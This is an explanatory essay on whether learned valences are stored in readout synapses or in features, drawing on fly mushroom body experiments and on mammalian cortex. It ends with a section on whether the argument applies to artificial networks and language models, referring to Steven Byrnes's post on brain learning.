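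The drop occurred only when the smell and the dopamine came in the right order, and each dopamine neuron acted only within its own compartment. Hige and colleagues also found that the overlap between two smells' sets of Kenyon cells determined how far the weakening and the learned avoidance spread from one smell to the other, as in the table above.

Activating dopamine neurons with light is a more selective teaching signal than a real shock, which affects many neurons at once. Hancock, Rostami and colleagues (2022), in *Visualization of learning-induced synaptic plasticity in output neurons*, therefore looked for the change after ordinary training. They placed a calcium sensor on the receiving side of the synapses in five groups of output neurons, all in the γ lobe, which the fly needs for short-term memory. The flies smelled one odour for a minute while receiving twelve shocks, and later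 a second odour without shocks. Three to four minutes after training, only one type of output neuron responded less specifically to the punished odour. This neuron, MBON-γ1pedc>α/β (here called the γ1 neuron), promotes approach. The other neurons' responses changed after exposure to the odours, with or without shocks.

This is the best evidence for a single storage site, but it covers only one lobe, one kind of lesson and the first few minutes. With about ten flies per group, it could also have missed smaller changes elsewhere.

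Learning does more than weaken responses at this site. *Response competition between neurons and antineurons in the mushroom body* reports recordings in which shocks reduced the γ1 neuron's response to the start of a smell but increased its response to the end. Different Kenyon cells signal the start and the end, so learning can give them different values at this neuron. Because the neuron promotes approach, these changes should make a fly less willing to keep going when it enters the smell and more willing when the smell fades.

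The evidence suggests that learning changes the Kenyon cell's side of the synapse. *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons* reports that calcium signals fell at some Kenyon cell terminals and rose at others, even along the same fibre, depending on how strongly each had responded at the start. Even if the change is in the Kenyon cell, it is mathematically a change to a readout weight, because it belongs to one connection between that cell and an output neuron.

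### Switching the output neurons on and off

If learning works by shifting the balance among output neurons, a researcher should be able to attract or repel an untrained fly by activating these neurons directly. Aso and colleagues made chosen output neurons sensitive to red light and put groups of about 20 flies in a dark circular arena, 10 cm across. They lit two opposite quadrants for 30 seconds and later lit the other two. Activating some types of output neuron drove the untrained flies out of the light, and activating others drew them in, even with no smell present.

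The effects added up as the weighted sum predicts. Activating two attracting groups of neurons together generally attracted flies more than activating either group alone. Activating an attracting and a repelling group together gave an intermediate result. Some of the strongest responses came from activating three to five types of neuron together, each of which had a much weaker effect alone.

Aso and colleagues also checked whether the neurons carry something like valence or simply trigger a movement, such as a turn. They tracked flies crossing a strip one centimetre wide at the edge of the light. Flies whose avoidance neurons were active often turned back there, but at different moments and in different directions. Across the combinations of neurons, the flies' preference for the light correlated strongly with how often they left the strip on the lit side (r = 0.91), but hardly at all with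 how fast they walked. Activating neurons that detect bitter tastes, in contrast, made flies speed up, and activating a broad set of projection neurons made them walk backwards. The output neurons apparently bias the choice, while other circuits determine the details of the movement.

This experiment shows that activity in the output neurons is enough to produce a preference. It doesn't show that the fly stores a preference there, since a fly with no memories behaved the same way. To test whether it does, Aso and colleagues used heat to block transmission from different output neurons in 23 strains of fly, from before training until a memory test two hours later. Nine strains remembered the smell paired with shock less well, but some flies had behaved abnormally even without the heat. When the researchers repeated the test with a milder blocker, only the strain with a blocked γ1 neuron still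 had a clear deficit. These flies avoided shocks and smells normally, so they could still sense both.

Activating the dopamine neuron that serves the same compartment could also replace the shock in training. The γ1 compartment comes close to meeting the three criteria for an engram, because its activity changes with the memory, blocking its output neuron impairs the memory, and artificial dopamine signals there create one. Whether the other output neurons are unnecessary is less certain. Aso and colleagues set a strict standard to avoid false positives and expected to miss some neurons, and a circuit with many parallel readouts can often compensate for the loss of one.

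### Learning to avoid a pattern that no smell produces

The readout hypothesis also implies that a fly should be able to learn to like or dislike any pattern of Kenyon cell activity, including one that evolution could not have prepared it for. Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies*, tested this by giving a random subset of each fly's projection neurons a channel that opens with heat. Warming the fly to 30 °C switched those neurons on. The resulting pattern did not match any real smell, and it differed between flies and even between the two sides of one brain.

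The flies spent two minutes at 30 °C, while half of them received 24 shocks. Each fly then walked freely along a track that ranged from 18 °C at one end to 35 °C at the other. The channels begin to open at about 25 °C, so a fly that had learned to avoid the pattern should stay in the cooler part. In the first five minutes, shocked flies averaged 97.9 seconds above 24 °C and unshocked flies averaged 144.9 seconds (43 and 42 flies, p = 0.019).

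The effect disappeared after the first five minutes and occurred only in flies with about 31 heat-sensitive neurons on each side. Flies with an average of 15, 16 or 21 showed no significant avoidance. The measure was noisy. In a control strain that lacked the channel, shocked flies spent 57 seconds more in the warm zone than unshocked ones. This gap was larger than the main result, though not statistically significant with 31 flies per group. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory makes the conclusion more credible. In that experiment, the researchers activated random Kenyon cells directly, bypassing the lateral horn, and flies still learned to avoid the pattern.

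### Likes and dislikes the fly never had to learn

Untrained flies approach cider vinegar and avoid other smells, and these preferences do not come mainly from the learned weights of the mushroom body. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* describes how the lateral horn receives the same projection neuron signals as the mushroom body and helps to encode how intense a smell is and whether it is good or bad. Its responses to smells do not depend on random wiring as those of the Kenyon cells do. In *Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024) recorded from mushroom body output neurons while flies smelled five odours that ranged from attractive to repulsive. All five excited the neurons, but the strength of the response had little to do with whether untrained flies liked the odour.

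The animal has to combine learned and innate valences before it acts. Eschbach, Fushiki and colleagues (2021), in *Circuits for integrating learned and innate valences in the insect brain*, found where this happens in fly larvae. They presented ethyl acetate, an odour larvae innately like, while activating neurons that signal harmful touch. They then measured the net distance the larvae crawled towards the odour as a fraction of the total distance they crawled. This was about +0.1 when the odour and the punishment had come at different times, but about −0.1 when they had come together, so the learned dislike had outweighed the innate liking.

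Eschbach and colleagues then used electron microscopy to trace every neuron that receives input from the mushroom body's output neurons. Several types of these neurons also receive input from the lateral horn. Approach pathways in both regions excite one group, and avoidance pathways in the mushroom body inhibit it. When this group is active, the larva turns less and so keeps moving in the same direction.

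In this arrangement, a smell with an innate value of +3 and a learned value of −8 would have a total value of −5, so the animal would avoid it. The innate liking would remain in the other pathway and would affect behavior again if the animal lost the memory.

Learning also affects activity in the lateral horn, the region for innate preferences. Some neurons there receive input from a mushroom body output neuron, and *Communication from Learned to Innate Olfactory Processing Centers* reports that they respond less to a smell after it has been paired with shock. Someone who recorded only from these neurons could decode the learned dislike, even though the synapses that changed during learning may all be upstream.

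A fly's innate likes and dislikes also influence the weights it learns. Huang and colleagues found that shocks and repulsive smells made certain dopamine neurons fire more, while attractive smells made them fire less. When a smell and a shock came together, the response of one of these neurons was roughly the sum of its responses to each alone. A shock paired with an attractive smell therefore produced a weaker teaching signal than the same shock paired with a repulsive one.

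### A short-term trace that controls a long-term one

Huang and colleagues recorded spikes from dopamine and output neurons in more than 500 flies, some for up to two days. After training with attractive smells, the γ1 output neuron's response to the punished smell recovered within about an hour, while the response of the output neuron in another compartment, α3, stayed low for more than 24 hours. Blocking the α3 neuron's output impaired memory at three hours but not at five minutes. Where the learned dislike is stored therefore depends on how much time has passed since training, as also seems to be the case in the cerebellum.

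But the α3 compartment appears to form its own lasting trace rather than receive a copy of the memory from γ1. The γ1 neuron normally inhibits the dopamine neuron that drives learning in α3. A few shocks weaken the γ1 neuron's response to the smell, which reduces this inhibition. In later rounds of training, the smell itself then excites the α3 dopamine neuron, which adds to the effect of the shock and helps the lasting trace form. Repeated pairings of smell and shock therefore leave a longer memory, whereas little remains of a single pairing once the short-term memory fades.

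To test this mechanism, Huang and colleagues used light to keep the γ1 neuron active during training, so that the inhibition stayed high. The flies remembered the lesson normally after five minutes but poorly after three hours. The mechanism also predicts that the interval between lessons matters. If it is very short, the fly's senses adapt to the smell, and if it is very long, the short-term trace fades before it can help. As predicted, six lessons spaced six minutes apart left a stronger lasting trace than six spaced one or fifteen minutes apart.

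This may explain an apparent conflict with an experiment by Aso and colleagues, in which flies needed the γ1 neuron for a two-hour-old memory even though the γ1 trace should have faded by then. The researchers blocked the neuron from training to test, which could have stopped the longer-lived memory from forming even if that memory is stored elsewhere.

### Unlearning by adding a second memory

A fly that repeatedly meets the punished smell without a shock gradually stops avoiding it, which is called extinction. Felsenberg, Jacob and colleagues (2018), in *Integration of Parallel Opposing Memories Underlies Memory Extinction*, found that extinction depends on combining the original memory with a parallel, opposing one. In the simplest account, the weakened synapses would instead recover and the fly would return to its original state.

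Researchers paired a smell with shocks and, half an hour later, presented it to the flies twice more without shocks. In a test at one hour, these flies avoided the smell less than flies that had not smelled it again. This weakening, called extinction, did not happen when the flies instead smelled a different odour that had never been paired with shocks. It also failed when the researchers blocked a group of dopamine neurons, many of which normally signal reward, during the re-exposure. Blocking them only during the final test made no difference, so the flies needed these neurons to learn that the shock was gone but not to act on what they had learned.

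Felsenberg and colleagues then recorded from the γ1 neuron, which promotes approach, and M6, which promotes avoidance. Training reduced the γ1 neuron's response to the smell, and the response was still low after extinction. By then the smell's input to M6 had also fallen, as it does when a fly learns that a smell predicts sugar. So after extinction the fly had both its original bad memory of the smell and a new good one.

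The two memories combine inside M6. The γ1 neuron inhibits M6 through synapses near the base of its receiving branches, so the inhibition acts after M6 has collected its input from the Kenyon cells. To add this step to the earlier example, suppose that the avoidance neuron's starting activity of 10 is an input of 15 minus an inhibition of 5, and that the inhibition is always half the approach neuron's activity.

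| | Approach neuron | Input to avoidance neuron | Inhibition | Avoidance neuron's output | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| After shocks | 2 | 15 | 1 | 14 | −12 |
| After extinction | 2 | 11 | 1 | 10 | −8 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the recordings. After the shocks, M6's output rose while its input showed no change. After extinction, the input fell and the output was no longer raised. Two sets of synapses now differ from their original state, although someone who measured only M6's output might conclude that the fly had forgotten the lesson. The balance is also still negative. Felsenberg and colleagues suggest that extinction is only partial because shocks change the connections to several output neurons, while extinction changes fewer of them.

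The circuit may also explain how the absence of a shock can act as a reward. After training, the smell activates M6 more strongly. In dissected brains, activating M6 together with a similar avoidance neuron excited dopamine neurons that end in M6's compartment. So if the smell arrives and no shock follows, M6 can trigger the teaching signal that weakens its own input. This step still lacks direct evidence. Felsenberg and colleagues could not detect the expected rise in these dopamine neurons' response to the smell, because the neurons' activity oscillated so much that it was hard to measure.

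If the bad memory survives extinction, the dislike should be easier to restore. Flies that were trained, put through extinction and trained again at first avoided the smell about as much as flies that had skipped extinction. Ninety minutes later, they avoided it more than flies trained only once.

Extinction depends on connections among the readouts as well as on the readout weights. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar built networks with 200 Kenyon cells and 20 output neurons. Networks without connections from the output neurons back to the dopamine neurons could learn that a smell predicts a reward or punishment, but they could not learn extinction, which requires an existing memory to influence the next teaching signal.

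When Huang and colleagues presented an attractive smell without shocks two hours after training, the long-term trace in α3 weakened, but presenting it after only ten minutes strengthened the trace. At ten minutes the smell still excited the α3 dopamine neuron, so the smell itself acted as a punishment.

Flies sometimes reverse part of the original change as well. McCurdy, Sareen and colleagues (2021), in *Dopaminergic mechanism underlying reward-encoding of punishment omission during reversal learning in Drosophila*, studied a task in which the shock moved from one smell to another. They recorded from 17 groups of dopamine neurons, and only one responded more to the first smell once the shocks had moved. Activating this group during the switch made flies give up their old dislike more readily, and silencing it made them slower. Its signal appears to weaken the connections to M6, which again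 adds an opposing memory. But in a different compartment, the shocks had weakened connections to an approach neuron, and these regained strength when the shocks stopped. That neuron excites the reward-signalling dopamine group, so in this task the partial recovery of the old synapses seems to trigger the new memory.

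## Do brains really leave the expansion fixed?

In the fly experiments, most learning happens where Kenyon cells connect to output neurons, as the theory predicts. But the theory also assumes that Kenyon cells sample the input channels at random, and that experience doesn't change what they receive. Neither assumption is exactly true of the fly, and they fit parts of the mammalian cortex even less well.

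### Random partners, unequal shares

A Kenyon cell receives its inputs through a handful of claw-shaped branches, each of which wraps around one terminal of a projection neuron. "Random" could mean that every channel is equally likely to fill each claw. It could also mean, more weakly, that some channels fill more claws than others but chance determines which ones meet in any particular cell.

Early tracing work suggested that the wiring was random in some sense. Researchers used dye to identify about half the inputs to each of 200 Kenyon cells, one cell per fly. No two cells had the same combination of inputs, and the only regularity they found was that some input channels connected to more cells than others.

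A much larger sample revealed more structure. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, used electron microscope images of a whole fly brain to identify the inputs to 7,102 claws on 1,356 Kenyon cells. For comparison, they reassigned every claw to a random terminal and repeated this shuffle 10,000 times. One group of channels, nearly all of which respond mainly to food smells, provided the input to 1,916 claws in the real brain but an average of only 1,422 in the shuffles (standard deviation 36). These channels also connected to the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance.

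When Zheng and colleagues cut their data down to the size of the dye study, the food group disappeared. In *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila*, Cheng, Charng and colleagues (2025) did the same with another fly's wiring diagram, and 200 partly traced cells looked random although the full network did not. The dye study was probably too small to detect the pattern.

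Much of the structure comes from where the neurons lie. The terminals of the food channels sit close together, and two of the three classes of Kenyon cells grow their branches mostly in that area. When Zheng and colleagues randomly assigned each claw to one of its five nearest terminals, the food channels filled 1,891 claws on average, close to the real number, and their extra convergence was no longer more than expected by chance. The wiring is therefore still nearly random within a neighbourhood, but the available inputs differ between neighbourhoods.

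The remaining class, the γ cells, samples more widely. In the fly that Cheng and colleagues studied, food channels reached all three classes, while many other channels, including some that carry pheromones, went mainly to γ cells. Kenyon cells that process vision also seem to sample their inputs randomly, but with some inputs much more common than others, according to *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* (Ganguly, Heckman and colleagues, 2024).

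### How the wiring sets priorities

Even a modest bias in the wiring can have a large effect, because Kenyon cells fire only above a threshold. Suppose that 10 of the fly's 50 channels each supply 3% of the connections, and the other 40 supply 1.75% each. Each Kenyon cell draws seven inputs at random and fires only if at least four are active. The table compares smells that each activate ten channels, in a mushroom body with 2,000 Kenyon cells.

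| Channels the smell activates | Kenyon cells that fire | Share of all Kenyon cells |
|---|---|---|
| The ten favoured ones | 252 | 12.6% |
| Ten of the others | 42 | 2.1% |
| Any ten, if all channels had equal shares | 67 | 3.3% |

A channel in the favoured group has 1.7 times as many connections as one outside it, but the favoured smell activates six times as many cells. These numbers are invented, and a real mushroom body has an inhibitory neuron that would reduce the larger response.

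This difference also affects learning. In the earlier example, a shock reduced each active connection to the approach neuron by 0.08. The same shock would lower that neuron's response by about 20 with 252 active cells, but by 3.4 with 42, so the fly would learn much more about the favoured smell from one shock. It would learn just as quickly that the smell predicts sugar, because the bias favours neither reward nor punishment. Evolution can therefore give some smells priority upstream of the readout without storing a like or dislike there.

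*Connectivity biases generate a learning hierarchy in the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that this happens in real flies. Some types of projection neuron connect to Kenyon cells up to 15 times as often as others, and types with more connections evoke broader responses. Flies formed robust memories of smells that activated more than 20% of Kenyon cells but learned poorly about smells that activated fewer than 10%. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the usual estimate that a typical smell activates 5–10% of the cells, so the cut-offs may depend on how one counts an active cell. An exception is a type called VL1, which has few connections but activates many Kenyon cells. Flies still fail to learn from it, so something else in the circuit must be able to block learning.

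Favouring some channels can make smells harder to tell apart. In a simulation by Zheng and colleagues, a readout distinguished smells best when the network gave every channel an equal share. With the real wiring, errors rose when the smells used other channels, and performance recovered only when all the activity passed through the favoured ones. They compare the arrangement to the fovea, the small part of the retina used for seeing fine detail. The simulation left out feedback within the mushroom body, so the effect on a living fly is unknown.

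These priorities appear to be inherited. In *Mushroom body input connections form independently of sensory activity*, Hayashi, MacKenzie and colleagues (2022) studied mutant flies that lack a protein most smell receptors need, which silences at least 37 of the 51 channels. They traced inputs to 250 Kenyon cells in these flies and 250 in normal ones. A channel for a male pheromone supplied 3.1% of the connections in the mutants and 3.4% in normal flies, and no other channel's share changed significantly either. Some of the least-sampled channels detect parasitic wasps and toxic microbes. Those smells matter, but flies avoid them innately, probably through pathways outside the mushroom body, so they have little need to learn about them.

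The biases also follow diet across species. *Drosophila sechellia* lives on noni, a toxic fruit that gives off pungent acids, while its close relative *D. simulans* and the more distant *D. melanogaster* eat many foods. *Evolution of connectivity architecture in the Drosophila mushroom body* (Ellis, Bervoets and colleagues, 2024) found that one acid-sensing channel supplied 3.2% of the connections in *D. sechellia*, compared with 0.7% in *D. simulans* and 1.0% in *D. melanogaster*. If all channels had equal shares, each would supply about 2%.

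Ellis and colleagues had less success linking a single channel to learning. None of the species learned well about farnesol, a smell that mostly activates one channel, although two of them sample that channel heavily. *D. sechellia* learned poorly about an acid from its favourite fruit. Smells that activated many well-connected channels were easier to learn, but this correlation rests on four smells, and *D. sechellia* also has trouble making dopamine. How broadly the expansion layer responds seems to matter more for learning than the strength of any one input.

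### Does valence leak into the features?

If food channels tend to connect to the same Kenyon cells, the expansion layer's activity may partly reflect whether a smell is good, even in an untrained fly. Cheng and colleagues compared the channels' responses to 46 smells with how much flies like those smells. Repulsive smells mostly activated channels that connect preferentially to γ cells, and attractive ones activated the food channels. A weighted sum of the channels' activity correlated with the flies' preferences (r = 0.59). The weights were derived from the same 46 smells, though, so the correlation probably overstates how well the sum would predict preferences for new ones.

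The grouping begins before the expansion. In locusts, *Neural manifolds for odor-driven innate and acquired appetitive preferences* recorded from 89 projection neurons and found that innately attractive odours produced similar activity patterns, distinct from those of unattractive odours. A random expansion largely preserves such similarities, but *Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships* (2023) suggests that the fly's circuit reshapes them. It found structure in the mushroom body's responses that was consistent across flies, and related this structure to how odours occur together in nature.

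A linear probe could therefore roughly predict innate liking from Kenyon cell activity. But innate preferences act largely through the lateral horn, so the grouping more likely helps flies generalize usefully from what they learn. If two smells of ripe fruit activate overlapping sets of Kenyon cells in every fly, a reward paired with one will also make the other more attractive.

### Exposure and reward both change the expansion layer

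Experience also changes how Kenyon cells and granule cells respond. *Representation learning in cerebellum-like structures* (Rudelt, Mikulasch and colleagues, 2025), a review, distinguishes changes that need only exposure to a stimulus from those that need a reward, punishment or similar signal of importance.

Kenyon cells in both flies and honeybees respond less to a smell after it has been presented a few times with no consequences. The neurons that feed them don't show this rapid drop, so the change probably happens in the expansion layer. In flies, a projection neuron's synapse onto a γ Kenyon cell strengthens if the γ cell becomes active shortly after the projection neuron, and weakens if the γ cell was active first. In the cerebellum, strong input that escapes inhibition strengthens the synapses from mossy fibres to granule cells, while weaker or more inhibited input weakens them.

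It may seem odd that repetition both weakens the response to a stimulus and helps the circuit learn its features. Rudelt and colleagues point to a theory in which inhibition learns to predict each input. For an input with activity r, the prediction error is

ε = r − Σ_k W_k q_k

where q_k is the activity of inhibitory neuron k and W_k is the strength of its connection. The inhibitory weights change until they cancel the part of the input that other activity already predicts. The excitatory weights change in proportion to what is left over. With repetition, most cells become quieter, while a few become more sharply tuned to something that the rest do not signal. This would improve the features for any later lesson.

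Reward-driven changes bear more directly on where values are stored. When researchers pair a smell with sugar a few times, the Kenyon cells' response to the smell rises within minutes. Short-term memories of punishment cause no such rise, but after repeated, spaced punishment, more Kenyon cells respond to the smell over the following hours and days. Flies also need one form of strengthening at the Kenyon cells' inputs for long-term memories of punishment, but not for short-term ones.

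Rudelt and colleagues propose that the expansion layer stores how much a smell matters, while the output connections store what the fly should do about it. In the earlier notation, learning changes the size of φ as well as the weights w. The table applies this to the approach and avoidance neurons from the shocked-fly example.

| | Approach neuron | Avoidance neuron | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New smell | 10 | 10 | 0 |
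| New smell, Kenyon cell activity doubled | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Punished smell | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| Punished smell, Kenyon cell activity doubled | 4 | 20 | −16 |

Doubling the activity strengthens an existing dislike but can't create one. If the smell later came to predict food, the same doubling would strengthen the new liking. What the animal had already learned about the smell's importance would therefore speed up new learning rather than interfere with it.

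The evidence for this idea is incomplete. Rudelt and colleagues also cite work in which a memory trace at the Kenyon cells' inputs was enough for a learned attraction but not for a learned aversion. In the simplified model, that could happen only if the smell was already slightly attractive. Otherwise, the expansion layer must hold some of the learned value's sign as well as its strength. A direct test would be to record from Kenyon cells while a smell that was previously punished is rewarded instead. If the proposal is right, the Kenyon cells' response should stay high while the output neurons' response reverses.

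Less is known about the cerebellum. Nicotine, which mimics a natural attention-like signal, can cause synapses onto granule cells to strengthen when they would otherwise weaken. But nobody has established whether teaching signals from climbing fibres change how granule cells respond.

### A bee model in which both stages learn

*A Simple Computational Model of the Bee Mushroom Body* (Peng and Chittka, 2017) shows what an animal might gain from changing the connections both into and out of its Kenyon cells. In the model, each Kenyon cell receives 5 to 15 random inputs, and only the 5% of cells with the strongest input become active. One output neuron represents attraction and another aversion. Reward strengthens the active inputs to Kenyon cells, and punishment weakens them. Each also weakens connections from Kenyon cells to the appropriate output neuron.

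Peng and Chittka trained the model on smells from a gradually changing series, rewarding smell 51 and punishing smell 65. Afterwards, the model responded most strongly to a smell slightly below 51, further from the punished one, although that smell was not used in training. Real bees do this too, and psychologists call it peak shift. When Peng and Chittka fixed the Kenyon cells' inputs and let only the output connections learn, peak shift disappeared.

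The model also learned the exclusive-or problem, in which it must respond to a mixture of two smells in the opposite way to either smell alone. It did this slightly better with fixed inputs. Changing the inputs helped the model generalize to new smells but made it harder to distinguish overlapping ones. The earlier theory of trained inputs concerned a different benefit, the number of arbitrary valences a readout can learn.

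In this model, the inputs do carry valence, since reward and punishment change them in opposite directions. This isn't consistently true in flies, where long-term memories of punishment also increase Kenyon cell responses. The model shows that a plastic expansion can explain peak shift, but not that bees produce it this way.

In the insect mushroom body, the division between features and readout is a good approximation, especially in the first minutes after a lesson. The sign of a learned value is stored mostly in the output connections. Longer training also changes the features, and it seems to do so mainly by making important smells stand out.

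### Smell in the mammalian cortex

In mammals, the olfactory bulb sends smell signals to several regions, including the piriform cortex. Bolding and colleagues (2020) describe the main neurons there as combining inputs from different and possibly random sets of channels, much as Kenyon cells do.

To test whether piriform activity has a built-in meaning, researchers made an arbitrary small group of piriform neurons sensitive to light. Mice learned to respond to the light by approaching if the researchers paired it with a reward, and by fleeing if they paired it with a shock. Warth Pérez Arias and colleagues did a similar experiment in flies, which learned to avoid activity patterns that no smell produces.

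The mouse result suggests that piriform neurons gain their value through learning, but it doesn't show which synapses change. Piriform neurons excite one another, so learning could strengthen connections within the chosen group as well as connections to a readout elsewhere. In another experiment, researchers silenced the piriform neurons that had been active when mice learned to fear a smell. The mice remembered the fear less well, although they could still detect and distinguish smells. This result is consistent with the fear being stored in the piriform cortex, but also with it being stored in a downstream readout, which would lose its input when those neurons were silenced.

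Recordings during learning help distinguish these explanations. In mice that learned which smells predicted a reward, piriform responses stayed largely the same, while many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which receives piriform signals, began to respond to the rewarded smells. This pattern is consistent with learning that changes the readout and leaves the representation largely stable.

Over days and weeks, however, piriform responses to the same smells drift. A linear readout trained on the first day performs close to chance about a month later. Fear training does not stop the drift. Features can therefore change without storing any learned value, which neither the readout hypothesis nor the distributed-feature hypothesis predicts. A mouse that remembers a smell for months must keep updating its readout or rely on a more stable signal in another region.

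### Why random wiring can still give consistent judgements

Animals with different random wiring can still generalise in similar ways, because a readout pools many cells. Suppose two similar smells share, on average, 50 of the 100 Kenyon cells that each activates. In another fly, the shared cells would be different, and their number would typically vary by about 5 if each cell were an independent draw. In the earlier example, the fly's learned balance for the similar smell was −4. Other flies with the same training would mostly fall between −3.6 and −4.4.

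Individual cells' responses are unpredictable, but the overlap between the cells responding to two smells depends mainly on how similar the smells' inputs are. If cells responded independently, having a hundred times as many would make the relative variation in this overlap a tenth as large. Real cells share inputs, so their responses are correlated and the variation shrinks more slowly.

Pooling can even make untrained responses consistent across animals. In *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses* (Mittal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), fly output neurons responded similarly across individuals although the Kenyon cells did not. Many Kenyon cells converge on each output neuron, which made this possible without learning. Agreement between animals is therefore weak evidence that they share the same features cell for cell, because it can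 also arise from different random features that preserve the same similarities.

### Regions where valence has an address

Other parts of the mammalian smell system have valence built into their layout. One is the cortical amygdala, which helps control innate reactions to smells. In *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, researchers exposed mice to TMT, a smell mice avoid, and labelled some of the neurons that responded. They then used light to activate a few hundred of the labelled cells. Mice avoided the light when it activated cells in the front of the region but were attracted to it when it activated cells in the rear, even though both groups of cells had responded to the same repulsive smell.

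In this part of the amygdala, the location of neurons largely determines whether they promote approach or avoidance, whereas in the piriform cortex, training determines what a group of neurons means to the mouse. The fly's lateral horn and mushroom body differ similarly.

The olfactory tubercle looks more like a set of learned readouts. *Opposing Roles of Dopamine Receptor D1- and D2-Expressing Neurons* studied two kinds of neuron there, D1 and D2, named for the dopamine receptors they carry. Mice spent more time in an area where light activated the D1 neurons and less time where it activated the D2 neurons. Earlier work by the same group had found that D1 neurons in one part of the tubercle responded to smells associated with sugar, while D2 neurons there responded to smells associated with shock. These cells resemble the fly's approach and avoidance neurons, but the activation experiment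 doesn't show that their input synapses store the memory.

A single region can also contain neurons for opposite values. *Mechanistic Resolution Required to Mediate Operant Learned Behaviors* reviews an experiment on two groups of neurons in the basolateral amygdala, one that responds to reward and one that responds to punishment. Animals learned opposite reactions to a neutral cue depending on which group was activated when they encountered it. In this role, the groups resemble the fly's dopamine neurons, which provide the teaching signal. According to the review, silencing the whole region would affect both groups at once, with unpredictable results. An experiment could therefore find no effect even in a region with many value signals.

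### The prefrontal cortex learns its features

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which helps control flexible behaviour, respond to particular combinations of conditions. A neuron might fire for a certain picture only during a certain task. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. These neurons do the same job as the expansion cells in the exclusive-or example. In monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects, the activity of such neurons was high-dimensional when the animals answered correctly and lower-dimensional when they made mistakes.

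But high dimension doesn't show that the features are random or fixed. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* tracked the same region while monkeys learned an exclusive-or rule from scratch. At first the activity was high-dimensional and mixed the conditions almost at random. With training, it became lower-dimensional and structured around the rule, which helped the monkeys apply the rule to new pictures.

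The prefrontal cortex fits the readout hypothesis early in training, when it resembles a random expansion and a readout could do most of the learning. It fits the distributed-feature hypothesis later, once the features encode what the animal has learned.

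## Does the argument carry over to artificial networks?

Artificial networks can resemble either the fly's mushroom body, where features stay mostly fixed, or the monkey's prefrontal cortex, where training reshapes them. An engineer can freeze a network's features and train only the readout, or train every layer. Even when every layer is free to change, the network sometimes behaves as if its features were frozen. The fly's example therefore can't show by itself where a language model stores its preferences, but it does suggest that one would need to know how much training changed the model's features.

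### What the inference needs

The argument from the mushroom body has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Learning changed the animal's choices, so it changed something in y = w · φ(x).
2. Learning did not change the features, φ.
3. Therefore learning changed the readout, w.

This argument applies to any system that meets the second premise, whether or not its features are random. Randomness supports the stronger conclusion that the readout holds all of the value. Kenyon cells sample their inputs largely at random, so they did not evolve with some cells assigned to good smells and others to bad ones.

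Features can be fixed without being neutral in this way. In the earlier example, a language model's pretraining builds a feature for what people approve of. Post-training could then change only the readout, but the resulting preference would still rely on that feature.

If training changes the features, the second premise is false and the conclusion no longer follows. The conclusion might still be true, since a network could learn its features for other reasons and store a particular preference in the readout. We would need evidence about that network to know whether it does.

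### Why innate circuits might have to train a readout

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses random expansion in a broader argument about how brains acquire goals. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a post last revised in January 2026, he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. He thinks the cortex, the striatum (a region involved in choosing actions) and the cerebellum at first produce signals that help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning. In his account, evolution still supplies the learning rules and the large-scale layout, and the brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth.

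One of Byrnes's reasons is that several of these regions seem to begin with a random expansion. The examples are the cerebellum, the hippocampus, one layer of many cortical areas and the fly's mushroom body. If each cell receives a random set of inputs, the neurons downstream can't have evolved to use that cell's signal in a particular way, so they have to learn how to use it.

Byrnes argues for randomness partly from the size of the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information, while an adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells. If each cell takes inputs from four of 30 nearby fibres, there are 27,405 possible combinations, so recording which one it uses takes about 15 bits. Recording this for all 50 billion cells would take more than 90 gigabytes. The genome therefore can't contain an arbitrary list of connections, although a short rule could still produce a regular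 pattern.

Natural selection would favor people who valued having many descendants, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons, if any, will represent that idea in a given person, so it can't wire an innate circuit directly to them. An innate circuit can, however, detect something simple, such as a blow to the face, and send out a teaching signal. Learning can then strengthen the connections from whichever neurons were active just before the blow to the neurons that trigger a flinch. A boxer could learn in this way to flinch when an opponent's shoulder twitches, even though no gene encodes anything about boxing.

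This step depends on the concepts having no labels that the genome could use. It doesn't require fixed features, and in Byrnes's account the cortex learns its concepts during life. Byrnes thinks programmers face a similar problem. Someone who wants an AI system to value curing Alzheimer's disease can't simply write code that points to that concept, because it is somewhere inside a huge learned structure.

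But the usual way of training artificial networks doesn't require anyone to find the concept. Backpropagation works backwards from an error in the output and calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to it. Training can then adjust all those weights, including the ones that build the features.

Byrnes acknowledges this difference and suggests why a brain would use a very wide layer with fixed weights when a layer that learns would probably work better. Sending error signals back through several layers may be difficult or impossible for neurons, whereas a single layer can learn with a simple rule like the one at the fly's output synapses. If that is why brains use random expansions, that reason doesn't apply to artificial networks. This seems to be the biggest obstacle to applying the argument to AI.

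### An objection from the wiring of the cortex

A commenter on the post accepts Byrnes's account of the cerebellum and the mushroom body but disputes the account of the cortex. Sensory areas of the cortex contain orderly maps, in which neighbouring cells have similar functions. Even if each neuron's inputs were drawn at random from a small neighbourhood, they would carry fairly predictable information, which evolution could use to organise the next layer. The commenter adds that connections between these layers aren't random, since they target particular parts of the receiving neurons. In animals raised without visual experience, cells in the visual cortex still respond selectively to the orientation of edges.

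Byrnes asked whether this selectivity also appears without retinal waves, the bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open and could serve as training data. The reader replied that blocking the waves badly disrupts the visual cortex. So the early selectivity may be partly learned, which makes it weaker evidence against Byrnes's view than it first seems.

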